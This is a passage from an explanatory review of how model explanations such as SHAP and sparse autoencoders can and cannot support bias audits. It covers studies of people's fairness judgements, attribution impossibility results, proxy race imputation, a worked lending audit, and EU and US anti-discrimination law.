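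None of these three SAE studies measured biased decisions. An auditor could do so by training several SAEs with different seeds, removing the gender features from each, and comparing the effects on interview rates. If the gender gap in interview rates closes every time on résumés that weren't used to choose the features, it matters little that the features differ between SAEs. If it closes for only one SAE out of ten, that result may be due to chance.

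The seed matters more when an auditor finds no relevant feature. If a feature for gender appears in only 30% of training runs, one SAE has a 70% chance of lacking it, and five independent SAEs have a 17% chance of all lacking it. Searching one SAE therefore can't show that a model doesn't use gender. Changing the names on the résumés is a more direct test, and it doesn't depend on which features the SAE learned.

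## How people judge fairness from explanations

An accurate explanation of a biased model helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion and acts on it. Some experiments measure how fair people think a system is. Others measure whether people rate a biased system as less fair than an unbiased one, or whether people's own decisions treat groups more equally. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. A loan officer might correctly conclude that a model is biased against women and still follow its recommendations to refuse them loans.

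### Ratings of a biased model and a corrected one

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, found early evidence in favour of explanations. They recruited 160 people online and showed each of them predictions about six defendants, made by a model trained on COMPAS data. For some participants, the model used the original data, and being Black raised a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending. For the others, the researchers had altered the training data to remove most of that effect. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

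- the weight of each feature in the model
- the share of past defendants with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this defendant that would reverse the prediction
- the outcomes of past defendants with identical or similar records

Participants rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. On average, they gave the original model lower ratings, although nobody had told them it was the more biased one. They also gave lower ratings when changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Explanations of the individual case helped participants identify these predictions more than explanations of the whole model did.

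The effect depended on what people already believed. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral basis for predicting crime, and they did not rate the original model as less fair. Every case in which race was decisive lay very close to the threshold, so some of the low ratings may have been given because the prediction could easily have gone the other way. The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the explanations would have led to fairer decisions.

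### The same advice with different explanations

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) measured decisions by asking 600 people to judge, with advice from a model, whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two models, but the researchers chose 14 biographies on which both models gave the same advice.

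People who saw gendered words rated the model's fairness 2.54 out of 5 on average, while those who saw job-related words rated it 3.53. Those who saw gendered words were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model's advice, according to Gallaga's summary of the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*. People who rated the model least fair overrode 52% of its advice, compared with 31% for those who rated it most fair.

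The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences were not significant. But the explanations did change the gender gap in errors. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they mistook male professors for teachers. Gendered words reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while job-related words widened it.

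A gap can shrink in this way without any improvement in judgement. The model labelled six women as teachers and was right about three of them. Suppose a participant distrusts those six labels, calls all six women professors, and follows the model on everyone else. She corrects three errors and makes three new ones, so she is right about 8 of the 14 people, as the model was. Yet the share of women professors mistaken for teachers falls from 75% to zero, the same as for men.

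That is a gain for anyone who wants equal error rates, though three teachers might now miss advertisements for teaching jobs. The gain also depended on the researchers' choice of biographies. All the model's errors on them matched gender stereotypes, so distrusting the model tended to narrow the gap. If a model used gender to correct an existing bias, the same distrust could widen the gap.

### Visible gender and a less visible proxy

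*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also notice bias that works through a proxy. The researchers asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid less often, then trained a model on these records. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The explanations showed how strongly each feature counted for or against the applicant.

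Explanations lowered people's ratings of the model's fairness by 0.89 points on a five-point scale when gender was visible, but did not significantly change the ratings when the university was visible instead.

In both cases, however, explanations made people's decisions less equal. The ratio of women's to men's approval rates fell by 0.13 when people saw gender and by 0.10 when they saw universities. People approved significantly fewer women, while their approvals of men did not change significantly. Some participants seem to have adopted the model's bias as their own. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

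*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) describes an experiment on bidding for rental housing. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations made people's decisions less fair in this experiment too, even after they stopped receiving the model's advice.

Visible gender made people override the advice on biographies but not on loans, possibly because the gendered explanations of the biographies offered no other basis for the advice. The loan explanations also listed features such as the size of the loan and the applicant's occupation, which gave people acceptable reasons to agree. One participant, who already knew that the model was biased, accepted a prediction that a woman would pay late, citing the "negatives aside from gender".

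People can also correct some bias without explanations. In the loan experiment, their decisions were consistently fairer than the model's. On the 14 biographies, the model mistook women professors for teachers more often than men professors, by 75 percentage points. The gap was 19.3 points for people who had the model's advice but no explanations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, found that recruiters produced fairer lists of candidates by gender than the AI did alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer. Experiments therefore need a group that receives advice without explanations. Otherwise, researchers may credit explanations with corrections that people would have made anyway.

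### When the verdict changes but the model does not

In these experiments, people's ratings depended largely on whether they could see a sensitive feature in the explanation, which is a poor guide to whether outcomes are unequal. By this standard, the lender that ignores race and approves only northern postcodes would look fair despite its very unequal approval rates, and the college model would look unfair because it uses sex to correct its predictions of women's grades.

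How an explanation is calculated also affects what people see. Suppose a lender subtracts 6 points from every woman's score. If SHAP uses all applicants as background data and half of them are women, sex has an attribution of −3 in a woman's explanation. If the background data contain only women, the attribution is zero. A woman refused a loan would see her sex among the reasons only in the first explanation, although the lender subtracted 6 points from her score in both cases.

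Changing the explanation method can also do the opposite and give race a nonzero attribution in a model that ignores it, as one of the two versions of SHAP did for the postcode lender. Someone who objects to any use of race might accept the lender's model after seeing one explanation and reject it after seeing the other.

None of these studies tested the effect of changing the background data, but the experiment with biographies comes close, since ratings differed by a full point for identical advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by making explanations that hide a sensitive feature. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) called such practices "fairwashing".

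But people's objections to sensitive features can change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their views after learning that a sensitive feature made a model more accurate or equalised its error rates. So it may help to give people information about outcomes alongside the explanation.

### Telling people about proxies and outcomes

Goyal and colleagues tried this in the second half of their experiment. After the first ten applicants, they told participants that the model approved women at only about two-thirds of the rate for men, below the usual 80% threshold. They also told some of the participants who saw applicants' universities which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

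The table shows the effects for people who saw universities. "Disclosure" means telling them about both the gap in approvals and the women's colleges.

| Change | Fairness rating | Ratio of women's to men's approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Adding disclosure, without explanations | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Adding disclosure to explanations | −0.66 | +0.16 |
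| Adding both, compared with neither | −0.46 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Disclosure made explanations much more useful. When people had both disclosure and explanations, they recognised the bias more often, and their approval rate for women was 10 percentage points higher than with explanations alone. Their accuracy fell by about 2 points, but some loss was likely, since the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often. Disclosing only the gap in approvals also helped people who had explanations, raising the ratio by 0.10.

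Disclosing the gap had a weaker effect on people who saw gender. Those given explanations approved 8 percentage points more women afterwards, but the rise of 0.09 in the ratio was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

As the last row of the table shows, people with both explanations and disclosure did not make significantly fairer decisions than people with neither, so disclosure may mostly have undone the harm that the explanations caused. Everyone also received some form of disclosure between the two rounds, so practice could account for part of the change. Goyal and colleagues recommend combining explanations with disclosure to help people notice indirect bias, but they did not find that the combination made decisions fairer overall.

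### A chart of the model's bias

The most favourable recent result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, decided whether to grant prisoners parole. Each participant did this alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart, in varying order. The chart showed how biased the AI was by race and how much each feature contributed. To isolate the participants' own bias, the researchers assigned the same set of criminal records to prisoners of each race and sex.

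They measured each person's accuracy separately for Black and white prisoners, took the absolute difference, and averaged these gaps across people. They did the same for male and female prisoners. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce for someone who is right 60% of the time about both groups.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
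| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Race gap in accuracy (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Sex gap in accuracy (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer, but the accuracy gaps between races would have fallen by about half even if the charts had no effect. People made four times as many decisions with the charts as alone, and chance differences between the groups shrink as the number of decisions grows. With only four prisoners of each race, an unbiased person can easily be right about three in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The researchers say they simulated this problem beforehand and found no significant effect, but none of the accuracy gaps they report is larger than chance would produce.

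They also found that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the chart, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% is hard to interpret because half of the prisoners had reoffended, so people who were right 60% of the time must have made more correct refusals than incorrect ones in total. Perhaps the average counts anyone who refused nobody as 0%, which would happen more often with eight decisions than with 32.

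Participants correctly identified the level of AI bias shown in the chart 65% of the time, and the group the bias harmed 60% of the time. They found the system harder to use with the chart, rating its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 73 with advice alone.

The charts may still be a good idea, but this experiment could not test their main purpose. The researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the AI's advice across groups, so the advice contained no real group bias for people to correct. A better test would use advice with a known bias, show that bias accurately in the chart, and give everyone the same number of decisions with and without the chart.

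## What a bias audit can conclude from explanations

An auditor who finds that postcode has a high attribution in a lender's model needs several more steps, each supported by its own evidence, to conclude that the lender discriminates.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Postcode has a high attribution | The calculation, with its method and background data |
| The model depends on postcode | The output changes when someone changes the postcode and leaves the other inputs alone |
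| Postcode causes the gap between groups | The gap shrinks under a stated change, and there are grounds for assuming what else would change with it |
| The lender discriminates | A legal or moral standard, and facts about the lender's reasons and alternatives |

### From attribution to dependence

An audit can safely conclude that a model depends on a feature for some combination of inputs if the feature's exact SHAP attribution is not zero and SHAP draws absent values from the background data regardless of the present ones. The attribution is an average of the changes in output from switching that feature, so at least one of those changes must be nonzero. However, the combination of inputs may not describe any real person. In a town where race and postcode always coincide, for example, switching one without the other produces a combination that no resident has.

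An attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the baseline applicant is a man, and being a woman adds 6 points to the score at his income but subtracts 6 at a particular woman's income. SHAP averages the two effects and attributes $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-6) = 0$ to her sex, although a man with her income would score 6 points more.

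In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus the average baseline output (the efficiency property). It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

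A model with one input is enough to show the problem. An applicant earns £40,000, and the baseline applicant earns £20,000. Here are three possible models:

| Points for income | Score at £20,000 | Score at £40,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of a small pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per extra £1,000 | 50 | 70 | +20 | Raises the score |
| 2 per extra £1,000 up to £30,000, then none | 50 | 70 | +20 | None |
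| 2 per extra £1,000 up to £35,000, then −2 | 50 | 70 | +20 | Lowers the score |

Completeness requires income to receive +20 in each model, because it is the only feature that can receive the 20-point difference. Linearity extends the problem to larger models, so income would still receive +20 if each model also added points for savings. Someone who reads only the attribution therefore can't tell the applicant whether earning more would help her.

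Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a test. Suppose an auditor uses attributions to test whether a model responds to a feature near a particular case. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a real response, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly finds none. If the model could be any piecewise linear function, as many neural networks can, then in the worst case

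$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A test that uses a model's attribution to infer its behaviour near a case does no better than a biased coin. A coin that reports a response 80% of the time detects 80% of real responses but correctly identifies only 20% of the models that don't respond. The proof works because a model's attribution and its behaviour near the case can vary independently, so for every model the test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong.

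A worst case may not resemble a lender's model, so the researchers also trained neural networks repeatedly on real data. They tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could show if raising a feature would raise the prediction on a wine-quality dataset, and if the network responded to a feature at all on small photographs. The methods performed close to random guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, on the grounds that a linear explanation can't describe a model with many linear pieces. But the income example needs only two pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* has its own impossibility result for simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. Group attributions would be less useful to an auditor when one group contains both income and a proxy for race.

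The theorem doesn't make SHAP values wrong. In all three models, income does account for the 20-point difference from the baseline applicant. An auditor can also still use SHAP values to split a fairness gap, because the split concerns differences in output, not the effect of a small change. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that the auditor knows to be linear, where dividing a feature's attribution by the applicant's distance from the baseline on that feature gives its exact weight.

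For other models, the auditor can query the model directly, rerunning it with incomes between £35,000 and £45,000 and comparing the scores. If the score differs from the applicant's present score over at least a tenth of that range, 30 randomly chosen incomes will reveal a difference with probability at least $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. If income has no effect in that range, the auditor will find no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a version of this result for any model with a known limit on how steeply its output can change.

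### From dependence to cause

Queries show how the model responds to postcode, but not why postcode helps it predict repayment. Suppose wages and rents are both higher in the north of a city, and people repay equally often everywhere. A model given applicants' incomes but not their rents might subtract points for a northern postcode, because the same salary leaves less money after rent in the north. An auditor who saw the negative attribution might wrongly conclude that northerners default more.

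A gap in scores can also have causes outside the model. If a lender gives 2 points for each £1,000 of income and women earn £3,000 less on average, splitting the 6-point gap among features assigns all of it to income. *On Explaining Unfairness* describes an alternative, FACTS, which splits the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. If £2,000 of the income difference arises because employers promote women less often and £1,000 because women work fewer paid hours, the promotion path accounts for 4 points and the hours path for 2. This is closer to what people usually mean by a cause, but the split is only as accurate as the causal diagram, and the lender's records may fit several diagrams equally well.

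### Can data show that explanations are fair?

Popoola and Sheppard argue that this dependence on causal assumptions permanently limits audits. They propose that explanations are fair if people with the same task-relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations, regardless of group. They conclude that no method can certify this from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

According to one proposition, any such explanation method gives the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair model. The proof sketch uses two models that agree on every case the method submits but differ elsewhere. This is a real limit on any finite set of queries, but the sketch covers only the submitted cases, while the proposition covers explanations of every possible input. An auditor who also runs the deployed model on the lender's actual applicants can detect any difference in how it treats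 them.

The causal argument is that each person in the data has only one sex, so the data can't show what explanation they would have received if they had been the other sex. Suppose again that women earn £3,000 less than men and that £1,000 is worth 2 points. In one world, employers pay women £3,000 less for the same work, so a woman would have scored 6 points more had she been a man. In another, employers pay both sexes equally, but the women who apply to this lender happen to be younger and so earn less. Being a man would not have changed a woman's score there. Both worlds can produce the same records of sex and income, the same model and the same attributions.

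That example supports a narrower conclusion than Popoola and Sheppard's. If sex is an input, an auditor can change it, rerun the model and compare the explanations without any causal assumptions. Causal assumptions become necessary when the auditor estimates what the woman's income would have been if she were a man. The condition itself doesn't require this estimate, because it compares different people who share the same relevant features. With enough such people in each group, the auditor could test the condition on ordinary data. The hard part is deciding which features are relevant and which are proxies, which usually depends on beliefs about causes as well as on values.

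Popoola and Sheppard's survey misreports a paper by Begley and colleagues. It says the paper found less accurate and less stable explanations for minority patients in healthcare, but the paper has no healthcare data and makes no such comparison. It uses the Adult and COMPAS datasets to split fairness gaps among features. The survey cites the supposed finding to support its warning about "double jeopardy" and several steps in its account of how unequal explanations arise. The fidelity gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues measured are better evidence of unequal accuracy, though they did not always disadvantage the minority.

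*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can deliberately alter a model so that its explanations mislead while its accuracy stays the same. Popoola and Sheppard's survey is also inconsistent about this paper, saying in one section that it proves the problem can't be fixed for post-hoc methods and in another that it gives specific constructions but no universal theorem. The first claim is hard to support, because the paper proposes a modification that makes existing explanation methods significantly more robust.

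### Fairness measures vary too

If explanations support so few conclusions, an auditor might prefer fairness measures alone. This is reasonable for a gap in approval rates when the lender has recorded everyone's group accurately, because the main uncertainty is then sampling error. Other fairness measures are less dependable.

Some audits check whether similar people receive similar decisions. They find each person's $k$ nearest neighbours in the data and calculate a consistency score:

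$$A_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \bigl(1 - |f(x_i)-f(x_j)|\bigr)$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of person $i$ and $f$ is the model's decision. An approved applicant with nine approved neighbours and one refused neighbour scores 0.9. If a small error in the recorded incomes replaces one of the approved neighbours with a refused one, she scores 0.8, although the lender has not changed a single decision.

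*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows when this can happen. If errors can move each person's data by at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between two people can change by at most $2\varepsilon$, because both may move. A neighbour may end up $2\varepsilon$ further away and an outsider $2\varepsilon$ closer, so the set of neighbours is certain to stay the same only if the nearest outsider is more than $4\varepsilon$ further away than the furthest neighbour.

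Maity added random noise to the Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets while keeping a logistic regression's predictions fixed. Neighbours changed most often in COMPAS, where the gap between neighbours and outsiders was smallest, and the scores changed accordingly. Taking the median over neighbours gave steadier scores than judging each person by the worst neighbour. Maity measures instability as the average size of each person's change, regardless of direction. Increases and decreases can cancel in a single score for the whole dataset, so that score may change by less than this average.

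Auditors may also have to guess people's race. US law generally bars lenders from collecting it for credit other than mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from names and addresses, including in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group $k$, let $a_k$ be the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that group, and let $b_k$ be the share of the group's members who live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to group $k$ is the product of the two, divided by the total of these products over all groups:

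$$\frac{a_k b_k}{\sum_m a_m b_m}$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and 3% of all Black residents and 1% of all White residents live in a certain area. Someone with that surname in that area has a 75% probability of being Black. This calculation assumes that surname and area are independent within each racial group. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another.

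Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, and matched each to the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record and good credit. These are the differences in monthly premium between Black and White voters:

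| | Self-reported race | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Adjusted for age, gender and local economic conditions | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Imputed race made the gap about 30% larger in both rows. By Xin and colleagues' counts, the method recognised only 65% of Black voters and labelled 32% of them White. They treat a figure of about 74% as the accuracy for Black voters, but it is the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black.

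Mislabelling alone would have made the gap smaller. If everyone paid the average premium for their true group, people labelled Black would pay only $2.08 more than White voters, because some of them are White. People labelled White would pay $0.37 more than White voters, because some of them belong to other groups, so the gap between the two labelled groups would be $1.71. The gap grew instead because the errors depended on where people lived. A method that uses addresses tends to label Black people in mostly White areas as White, and White people in mostly Black areas as Black. Imputed race is therefore partly a measure of neighbourhood, which also affects premiums.

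Neighbourhood probably matters more here than it would for most loans, because the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. The error can also go the other way. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which imputed race overstated disparities and one study of loan approvals in which it understated them. They also cite Kallus and colleagues (2022), who showed that imputed race usually can't determine a disparity exactly and proposed reporting the range of disparities consistent with the data.

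Explanation methods don't avoid this problem, because comparing attributions between racial groups requires the same labels. An auditor who uses imputed race should report a range for both the fairness gap and each feature's share of it. This is increasingly important in insurance, where Colorado's draft testing rules and a New York circular allow for inferring protected characteristics.

### An audit of one lender

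Suppose a lender's model uses income, debts, missed payments and postcode to decide on 4,000 applicants, 2,000 from each of two ethnic groups. The applicants have reported their own ethnicity, which the model does not receive. An auditor obtains these invented results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval rates | 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13) |
| Fall in the gap when both groups receive the same mix of postcodes | 6 points |
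| Postcode's share of the gap in five SHAP calculations | 5.1 to 6.2 points |
| Fall in the gap from the same change of postcodes in 25 retrained models | 3 to 8 points |
| A retrained model without postcode | Gap of 5 points, AUC of 0.775 instead of 0.780 |
| Refused applicants who received a wrong main reason | 8% and 13% |

The auditor should write down the measures, methods and settings before seeing any results. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou cite a warning that companies have considerable room to promote their own interests when they can choose which explanation to return. An auditor who tries several settings and reports the most striking result creates a similar problem.

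The audit begins with outcomes. The 10-point gap in approval rates is clearly more than chance, but the auditor can't calculate true positive rates because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could estimate those rates by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, though some of them would default.

Next, the auditor reruns the model with each applicant assigned every postcode in turn, keeping the other inputs unchanged, and averages the decisions. The gap falls from 10 points to 4, which establishes that the model depends on postcode and that this dependence contributes to the gap. Some of the altered applicants will be unrealistic, such as people on very low incomes in the most expensive district. The auditor should therefore repeat the test, giving each applicant only postcodes where people with similar incomes live, and report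 whether the result changes.

Attributions come third. They help the auditor find which inputs to change when a model has hundreds, and divide the gap among the inputs. The auditor explains approvals instead of scores, uses the same background data for both groups, and repeats the calculation with fresh background samples. The range of 5.1 to 6.2 points describes the variation between calculations but excludes the uncertainty from having only 4,000 applicants, which the auditor can estimate by resampling the applicants.

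An auditor can use a second explanation method to find weak conclusions. Suppose LIME also shows that postcode favours group 1, but the two methods give opposite results on whether debts widen or narrow the gap. Adding more methods and taking the majority result would not help, because the methods calculate different quantities. The auditor can instead give both groups the same mix of debts and rerun the model. If the gap moves by only 0.2 points, the discrepancy is too small to matter.

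All 25 models trained with the lender's usual procedure rely on postcode enough to affect the gap, so the finding is not specific to one random seed. The model without postcode may be the most useful result in the audit, because it halves the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining gap of 5 points shows that other inputs also differ between the groups. The auditor should check this model on new applicants before recommending it.

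The last check tests whether refused applicants are given the right reasons. For 300 refused people in each group, the auditor sets each input in turn to a typical value among approved applicants and records which change raises the score most. If that input is not the main reason in the refusal letter, the auditor counts the letter's reason as wrong. The error rates are 8% in one group and 13% in the other. The 95% interval for the 5-point difference runs from just above 0 to 10 points, so the groups probably differ, but the difference may be very small. The result also depends on which values the auditor treats as typical.

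The auditor can report that the lender approves group 2 less often, that its model relies on postcode, and that giving both groups the same mix of postcodes would remove about 6 points of the 10-point gap if nothing else changed. The audit has not established that postcode causes 60% of the discrimination. It also has not determined whether postcode predicts repayment because of local unemployment or because lenders avoided those areas in the past, how many good applicants the lender refuses in each group, or whether the lender has an adequate reason for using postcode.

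Popoola and Sheppard recommend a similar audit, which also begins with outcomes. They add a comparison of how much people in each group would have to change to be approved, a repeat of the tests on later data, and a study of whether people from the affected groups understand the explanations. The last two would improve the audit above. The study would help because a refusal letter can give the right reason in words that the applicant can't use. But they also treat any EDiff above zero, meaning any change in attributions when the protected attribute changes, as procedural unfairness. Under this rule, the college model that uses sex to correct its underprediction of women's grades would count as unfair.

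### What European law asks

EU law defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Evidence that a model depends on sex may support a claim of direct discrimination. The model used by the lender above does not take ethnicity as an input, so a claim would more naturally be one of indirect discrimination. The gap in approvals would then matter more than any attribution, and the lender would find it harder to argue that using postcode is necessary, because the model without it is nearly as accurate.

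*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (Vale, El-Sharif and Ali, 2022) examines the use of such explanations under this law. According to El-Sharif's summary, the paper found the methods useful in many cases but too limited to guarantee fairness on their own. This is consistent with the audit above, where the attributions were mostly useful for deciding what to test.

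The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) groups the Act's response to discrimination into four parts: invoking existing non-discrimination law, setting requirements on bias and data quality, creating a new exception to the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and requiring transparency. The exception lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. An auditor who can use the exception has less need to guess people's ethnicity from their names.

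The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, published by Tech Policy Press, questions whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of AI outputs are suitable for this purpose. Most high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, so a lender needs to check the final timetable for each duty.

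A person who suspects discrimination may still struggle to obtain the evidence. *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act* (2025) concludes that disclosure is never automatic and often involves strict procedural requirements. A proposed directive on AI liability would have provided another way to obtain evidence before trial, but the EU withdrew it.

### What American law asks

The legal importance of a fairness gap in US lending changed in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit, and a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977, the regulation had included an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed that test effective July 21,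 2026. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Under the agency's reading, a 10-point gap in approvals does not by itself violate the Act. Evidence about inputs then matters relatively more, although a high attribution to postcode would not prove that anyone at the lender meant to discriminate. Courts may read the Act differently, so a lender still has reason to measure its gaps. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact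 and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the rule's other changes, which concern discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule left in place a lender's duty to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them. Those reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered.

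The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use credit scores to choose their reasons for refusing an applicant. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. An income between the two averages could be a reason for refusal under one method but not the other, just as the choice of background data can change a SHAP explanation.
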